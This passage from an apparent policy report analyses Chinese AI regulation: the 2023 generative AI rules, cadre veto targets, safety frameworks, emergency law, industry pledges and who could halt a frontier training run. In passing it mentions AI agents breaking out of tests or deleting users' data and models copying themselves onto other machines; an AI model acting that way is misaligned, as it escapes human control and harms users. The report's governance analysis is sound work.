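In 2022 Beijing missed its published growth target by more than 2 percentage points in the name of public health. The target was about 5.5 percent, and the economy grew by only 3.1 percent. Xi had personally committed himself to the "dynamic zero-Covid" policy, under which officials locked down whole cities for months to stop infections. Beijing abandoned the policy in December, after street protests. By the rough estimates earlier in the report, the shortfall was several times what even the more expensive version of a one-year training halt would cost.

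The other episode involved a technology that Beijing wanted to lead in. In March 2011, five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear power plants and ordered safety inspections. Approvals resumed in October 2012, but only for sites on the coast. Before the accident, officials had talked of at least 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. Afterward they set a target of 58 gigawatts, and China finished 2020 with about 50.

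The nuclear pause is the closest thing to a precedent for conditions on frontier AI. It lasted 19 months, exempted reactors already under construction and reduced China's planned nuclear capacity. But it happened under Xi's predecessor, after an accident that drew worldwide attention, and China didn't risk losing a race by waiting. Restraint on AI would have to come before an accident, or after a much smaller one, and while American companies kept training models.

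The technology crackdown mostly spared the industries Beijing considered strategic. Regulators targeted payments, shopping, ride-hailing and tutoring, while the state kept funding chips and AI research. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, was able to list in Hong Kong in December 2021.

### What the 2023 rules on generative AI lost

The CAC completed its rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It decided almost at once that they were inadequate, and on 11 April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), included demands that no developer could have met. Model output had to be "true and accurate", although all language models sometimes make things up. Developers also had to guarantee the accuracy and objectivity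 of their training data, much of it copied from millions of websites.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier, lobbied quietly, according to Singer and Sheehan. Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* also names Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies whose comments appear to have shaped the final text. Comments from research institutes under government bodies such as MIIT appear to have shaped it too, so some of the pressure came from inside the state.

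The comment period closed on 10 May. The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May, and seven agencies issued it together on 10 July.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Arguably covered | Exempt, if the public gets no service |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take steps to make it more accurate and transparent |
| Training data | Providers guarantee accuracy and objectivity | Providers take effective steps to improve quality |
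| Banned content | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension; no fines of its own |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Unchanged |

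The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* says the "true and accurate" requirement was dropped because critics objected. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) also takes the new signatories, especially the NDRC and the science ministry, as a sign that Beijing wanted to leave room for innovation.

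Some of the concessions were small. The fine that regulators dropped, 100,000 yuan or about $14,000, would have been trivial for Baidu, and they kept the power to suspend a service. They also kept nearly all of their political controls. The Carnegie Endowment found that after July the CAC treated registration more like a licence, withholding its acceptance until it was satisfied with a model. A draft standard in October 2023 required acceptable answers to over 90 percent of prompts on sensitive topics such as ideology. When the pressure to develop grew, Beijing relaxed the rules on accuracy and kept the ones that protect the Party. A rule against dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend if the leadership saw those capabilities as a threat to its own control.

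The exemption for research matters most for frontier models. Under the July text, a laboratory can train a model of any size without being subject to these rules, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. The April draft may not have covered much more. In DigiChina's English translation, it applies to research and development generally, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only developers who serve the public. Either way, regulators who wanted a threshold for training would have to write a new rule.

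The 2017 AI plan played some part in the retreat. While the draft was still under debate, Sheehan wrote that the plan's goal of global leadership was an important consideration in Chinese arguments over AI regulation, and especially prominent in this one. This is better evidence of lock-in than anything officials said in autumn 2026, because here a goal in a plan counted against an actual rule. But the shock of ChatGPT, a weak economy and new American controls on chip exports also gave Beijing reasons to soften the draft, and it might have done so without the plan.

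### Singer and Sheehan's cycle

Singer and Sheehan see these swings as a cycle. When technological confidence and growth are both strong, Beijing has room to tighten control, and when both are weak, it loosens control to help companies catch up.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
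| 2020 to late 2022 | High, with a lead in facial recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown, first binding rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser rules |
| From early 2025 | High after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled when they wrote in July 2025 |

They argue that growth and leaders' confidence in China's technology diverged in 2025 for the first time since 2017. But their own account suggests that the two also diverged in the first period, when growth was healthy but leaders believed China was behind in technology. Policy was loose then, which suggests that confidence in technology affects policy more than growth does.

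Some events don't fit the periods. In April 2018, when rules were supposedly at their loosest, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the news app Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently closed another app from the same company, ByteDance. Toutiao used algorithms to choose each reader's news, and its founder had publicly denied that it needed an editor-in-chief. The Carnegie Endowment found that the rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of that dispute. They took effect in March 2022, during a year of very poor growth. Beijing seems to respond to direct challenges to the Party's control of information at any point in the cycle.

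With only four periods and two conditions, almost any pattern would look plausible. The theory is still useful for AI because it implies that today's combination of strong technology and a weak economy could lead Beijing either to put growth first or to set it aside.

### Cheap controls in 2025 and 2026

Beijing has added controls since 2025 despite weak growth. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025), which took effect that September, require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. Four agencies issued the measures, but the NDRC, which was prominent in 2023, was not among them. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year because of the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules.

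The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since the start of 2026, is more mixed. According to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, it combines state support for AI research with ethical norms and safety supervision. It ties penalties to the harm done and allows leniency for companies that comply in good faith.

Other controls are meant to keep AI talent and companies in China. Authorities in Zhejiang screened DeepSeek's potential investors in 2025, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. In April 2026 Beijing stopped the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta and barred its founders from leaving the country. State Council rules announced in July allow exit bans on people who endanger China's industrial and technological security by breaking limits on technology transfers, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, teknoloji güvenliğini tehlikeye atan vatandaşlarına yurt dışına çıkış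 yasağı uygulayacak*.

The new rules support the idea that technological confidence brings tighter control, even when growth is weak. But none of them forced Beijing to choose between control and growth. Labelling a video takes very little effort, and the exit bans are meant to help China win. The mandatory safety standard now being drafted for agents may be a stricter test, because a demanding version would slow the adoption that AI Plus calls for.

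### Can leaders simply rewrite the plans?

Foreign commentators sometimes dismiss China's AI regulations because Xi and the Party can ignore their own rules. Sheehan accepts that this is partly true but argues that it leads people to overlook how the rules affect companies. The same objection applies to the plans. If the leaders who set the 2030 goal can drop it, the goal shows what they want but doesn't limit what they can do.

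Considerable evidence supports this argument. Beijing set no growth target for 2020 because of the pandemic, and it missed the 2022 target without any visible penalty for the leaders who had set it. From 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, a plan to dominate advanced manufacturing, after the United States objected to it.

But the subsidies behind Made in China 2025 continued after the name disappeared. Reversing a policy also doesn't always undo its effects. Leaders relaxed the property limits, but home buyers didn't return and developers didn't recover. Dropping the 2030 goal would likewise leave cities with their data-centre debts.

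The plans may also affect what leaders want. Xi depends on ministries and local governments for information about AI, and many of the officials who supply it have careers or budgets that depend on expansion. Some of the institutes that asked for weaker rules in 2023 were under MIIT, which promotes the industry. A leader who hears mostly from such people may sincerely prefer growth and never feel constrained.

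A public commitment by Xi himself may be harder to abandon than a plan. He kept zero-Covid for most of 2022 as the damage from it grew, then dropped it within weeks. He has tied himself less closely to the AI drive, and in 2025 he publicly questioned whether every province should join it, so he could probably change course on AI with less embarrassment.

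## Could AI safety become a binding duty for officials and companies?

Restraint on AI would last longer if it did not depend on Xi's continued attention. China's leaders have not yet tied AI safety to officials' careers, which is how they have made safety goals last in other fields. A mayor who delivered strong economic growth could still lose a promotion over accidents or pollution.

### How a veto target works

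Strong growth can't make up for a missed veto target (一票否决, literally "one-vote veto"). A county head who scores 95 out of 100 but misses a veto target ranks below a rival who scores 70 and misses none. When Maria Edin studied townships in the 1990s for *State Capacity and Local Agent Control*, the usual veto targets were birth control and public order.

A binding target in a five-year plan is not automatically a veto target. The plan for 2006 to 2010 was the first to separate binding targets from expected ones, and its binding targets included a 10 percent cut in sulphur dioxide emissions. In November 2007 the State Council went further and told evaluators to apply the veto to officials who missed their energy and pollution targets.

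### Ceilings on accidental deaths

Years of worsening accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces led Beijing to try something similar for safety, according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). From 2004 it gave each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on accidental deaths in categories such as coal mining and traffic. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion.

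In a 2017 study, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. No governor can control the last few road accidents in December, so honest totals should land just above the ceiling about as often as just below it. Instead, in every category, the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling. If the ceiling was 1,000 deaths, for example, a province was far more likely to report 995 than 1,005. Officials close to the limit most likely hid some deaths or recorded them elsewhere.

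The ceilings probably saved lives as well. Some provinces also adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules for city officials, and reported deaths fell further there than in other provinces. Nationally, the official count of accidental deaths fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to about 72,000 in 2012. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fall was real, and Beijing was closing thousands of small, dangerous coal mines in the same years.

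Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials with few deaths falsely reported extra ones to avoid a lower ceiling the next year. They found no sign of this.

### Sulphur dioxide, and what it cost

The sulphur target is a closer parallel to restraint on AI, because officials had to give up some growth to meet it. In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur emissions the main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) compares cities inside the Two Control Zones, where the government had long regulated acid rain and sulphur more strictly, with cities outside them, before and after the change.

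This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison cities from the change in the zones and attributes the rest to the policy. If emissions had fallen by 12 percent in the zones and 5 percent in the comparison cities, for example, the estimated effect of the new evaluations would be a 7-point cut. Chen and colleagues found significant falls in both emissions and economic growth. They concluded that officials in the zones were willing to give up some growth for cleaner air. Some of the lost growth may have moved to cities outside the zones, so the national loss was probably smaller than the local one.

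The evaluations may have had a large effect on national emissions. The previous five-year plan had also called for a 10 percent cut in sulphur dioxide, but did not specify consequences for officials who failed. Emissions rose by about 28 percent between 2000 and 2005. In the next five years, with officials' careers at stake, they fell by about 14 percent, according to official figures. Subsidies for cleaning equipment at power plants also helped.

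Officials also manipulated pollution data. *Compliance, Efficiency, and Instrument Choice* (Stoerk 2017) compared official sulphur figures with NASA satellite readings and found that they disagreed at first, when the central government could not yet monitor emissions properly. Later research by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, cited in *E vs G*, found a similar problem with PM10, a measure of airborne dust and soot. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent as soon as automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could alter.

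Even accurate measurement does not stop officials from doing the minimum. Cao, Weng and colleagues, in *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, used daily data from Chinese cities to show that air quality became significantly worse once a city was certain to meet its yearly target. If a city needs 292 days of good air and reaches the 292nd in early November, its factories can run harder for the rest of the year.

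### Which of these conditions AI meets

These targets worked, as far as they did, because officials could count the harm, a particular person was held responsible for it, and someone checked every year. The sulphur case shows that an independent measurement that the person being evaluated can't change matters just as much.

Counting is the hardest condition for AI to meet. The worst accidents would be rare or might never happen, so a ceiling on them would be a poor measure of how careful a city had been. If careless oversight created a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, a mayor who served four years would have a 96 percent chance of leaving office without one. Smaller incidents, such as agents that break out of tests or delete users' data, happen often enough to count. But if an incident could keep a mayor from being promoted, companies and cities would have reason to hide it, as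 provinces seem to have hidden deaths. That would undermine the mandatory incident reporting that Gong Ke proposed.

A better target would measure precautions. The CAC could require every new frontier model to pass tests for dangerous abilities at a laboratory that the developer's home city does not control, and lower officials' scores for any model that was not tested. Cities might then do only what the tests required, much as they let air quality slip after meeting their targets. The CAC would also have to update the tests as fast as the models change.

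Finding a responsible official may be easier. Party rules from 2017 make the head of each Party committee chiefly responsible for cybersecurity in the area or organisation the committee runs, and Beijing could extend those rules to AI. Most frontier developers are in four cities, so only a handful of mayors and Party secretaries would be involved. But The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024), which draws on interviews, describes a wider trend towards evaluating officials less on individual results and more on collective responsibility. Officials can more easily neglect a duty when the whole leadership group shares it.

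The yearly check would also need to change, since a laboratory can train and release several models between checks. Beijing could check each model instead, and its registration system already works that way.

Career penalties would probably help most with limits on AI use, which depend on local enforcement, and less with a halt in frontier training.

### The third safety framework

The most detailed official Chinese text on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee wrote under the CAC's guidance. The government released it on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of "recursive self-improvement". The framework says people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction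 will outrun human foresight and control.

The same concern leads Amodei to propose a speed limit, but TC260 does not propose one. The passage introducing its principles gives equal weight to development and security, then makes innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), with preventing risk as the starting point and purpose of governance. A reader could cite the preface to argue for slowing work on a self-improving system, or the "first priority" to argue for continuing it.

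The framework also includes guidance for developers on building models, a scheme for grading risks and an appendix on managing agents. Companies have no legal duty to follow any of it. The foreign ministry described the contents as recommendations when it presented the new version, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The framework's influence comes later, through technical standards. TC260 based a list of planned standards on the first edition, from 2024. Most Chinese standards are recommended, and their numbers begin with GB/T. The numbers of mandatory standards begin with GB alone, and companies may not sell products that fail them. The planned standard for agents would be mandatory. According to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted by Outlook India, no other country has a mandatory standard for agents.

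Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on the second edition, argued that the yearly updates also help the CAC, the internet regulator, keep its influence over AI policy while other agencies' influence grows. If so, the CAC has an institutional reason to keep raising new risks, whatever the economic planners want.

### The emergency plan

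The national emergency plan has more legal weight. In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new version, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that officials should monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously.

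China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI in practice guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The guidelines, which are advisory like the safety framework, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

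Once an emergency has begun, the law lets governments close sites, restrict equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. Officials could use those powers to shut down a data centre whose model was attacking a power grid. Before any harm occurs, the law's powers are mostly about warning people and protecting places at risk. It would be hard to classify a model as an emergency if it was still in training and had caused no harm, even if it performed alarmingly well on a hacking test.

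Shutting down servers would also do little about a model people had already downloaded. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. For these models, the first two phases matter much more than the third.

### Pledges, and the association that collects them

Zhang and colleagues describe several voluntary safety promises by Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that added a promise to assess the risk of abuse in "frontier fields".

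The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the meeting that updated the pledges. It is a network of research institutes and universities and can't license or punish companies. It is reportedly housed in the NDRC, which gives it access to economic planners, but the NDRC is also responsible for AI Plus. Geopolitechs expected a new international AI organisation led by China to replace the association as the country's main body for AI safety diplomacy.

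In another pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Each signatory was also meant to publish a safety framework stating its thresholds. By the end of 2025, none of the three Chinese companies had done so, and some Western signatories had not either. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell when a company ought to stop.

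Companies that publish safety policies can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, arguing that one company pausing alone would achieve little. A Chinese company would face the same problem, as well as pressure from city government shareholders to keep growing.

There is little public evidence that Chinese companies carry out the tests. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not release the results.

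### The AI law

China still has no general AI law. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina. It included the project in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 that would have required AI providers to assess risks before and during deployment and maintain a system for managing them.

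In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft law from its plan and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who contrasts this with the two previous years. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes the change as a move from a single AI law to working within existing laws. Officials may have worried that the law would slow companies down, but a general law is also hard to write while the technology and its risks keep changing.

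Legislative work on AI sped up again in 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). On 11 May, the State Council promised in the preface to its legislative plan for the year to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in National Law Review's (2026) translation. Later that month, a vice-minister of justice included the same task in the ministry's agenda for the five-year plan, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026).

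In July, Xi supported the idea of more laws. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", including laws and emergency systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that advocates halting frontier AI.

The most specific account so far came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, who said the new legislation would cover AI's whole life cycle, from development to use, as well as data and computing power. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods, regular reviews to remove outdated provisions, and "sandboxes" where companies could experiment under supervision, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report.

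If the law does cover development, it could close the gap that regulators left in 2023, when they exempted research from the generative AI rules. But it might also protect companies from stricter rules, since the official aim is "healthy development" and the agency describing it is responsible for growth. Even if a draft is submitted in early 2027, the law might not take effect until 2028, because the legislature's Standing Committee usually considers a bill three times.

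### A numerical limit, for exports

The Chinese government has shown that it can set a technical threshold for powerful models when it wants to. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need permission to transfer the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Kimi K3 already meets the size threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

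A ministry spokesperson said the draft controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control". But they would apply when a company sent a model abroad, not when it trained one, and open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Alibaba, which plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, could train them in China without seeking permission. The draft shows that writing a threshold is not the main obstacle to a training rule, though parameter counts are a crude guide to danger because a small model can be better at hacking than a much larger one.

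### Frontier safety policies through the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues want the government to make safety promises compulsory, without waiting for a new law, by requiring every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy. In this document, the developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of each would be alarming, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023.

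They argue mainly that these policies fit the emergency system China already has. Choosing thresholds and safeguards belongs to the first phase, prevention and preparedness. Regular testing belongs to the second, monitoring and early warning, like seismologists' monitoring for earthquakes. Officials could therefore present the policies as an extension of Chinese practice, which might matter to a government that is suspicious of American safety proposals.

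The registration system would enforce the requirement. A developer already has to document its training data and monitoring plans and show that its model passes a security assessment before offering it to the public. The current national standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, mainly to do with content, discrimination, commercial practices and individual rights. Under the proposal, the developer would add two things:

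- a safety policy with several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, and the safeguards planned for each
- results from tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps using the set that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built

Suppose a company registers a model that can find simple software flaws but not exploit them. Its policy says that once a model can carry out a complete attack on its own, the company will withhold the weights and limit access to approved security firms. When its next model carries out such an attack in testing, the company already knows which restrictions it must apply, and the CAC can refuse to register the model if the company doesn't apply them.

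TC260 came close to this in a February 2024 draft of its security requirements, in which it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The proposal would go further by adding a test for risks of this kind.

The proposal would slow some releases but not necessarily stop training. Registration applies to services for the public, so a company could keep training a dangerous model for internal use, including research on its successor. A company could promise in its safety policy to pause training at a certain threshold, but it would write the policy itself and might set the threshold very high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on good tests, suitable thresholds and companies keeping their word, and that it works less well against dangers nobody has thought to test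 for. They also cite research showing that the high cost of a pause tempts developers to comply only superficially.

### Who could stop a training run today?

| Instrument | Legal force | Could it stop training now? | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Recommendations | No | Nobody |
| Company pledges | Voluntary | Only if the company decides to | The company's managers |
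| Registration under the 2023 rules | Binding | No, but it can block a public release | CAC |
| Emergency Response Law | Binding | Yes, once an emergency has begun | Local governments or the State Council |
| Draft export controls | Not yet in force | No, they cover transfers abroad | Commerce ministry |
| General AI law | Not yet adopted | No | Depends on the text |
| Mandatory frontier safety policies | Academic proposal | No | CAC, if Beijing adopted the idea |

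Before an accident, halting a training run would therefore need a special order. The 2015 National Security Law allows reviews of key technologies that could affect national security, and officials could probably stretch it to cover one. More likely, the CAC would summon the company's executives and tell them to stop. Chinese regulators often work this way, and a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product would be unlikely to refuse or go to court.

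The CAC by itself could probably impose a pause of a few weeks on one company. A longer halt, or one that covered every laboratory, would conflict with the work of the NDRC and the industry ministry, so the decision would go to the top of the Party. The CAC also serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs, so it could take its case to him directly.

To enforce a safety duty, the government would first have to know that something was wrong. CNA reports that China relies on developers' duties, standards and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has suggested. Rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a worrying test result does not count as one. If a laboratory discovered that a partly trained model could copy itself onto other machines,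 it would probably have no clear legal duty to tell anyone until the model had done so.
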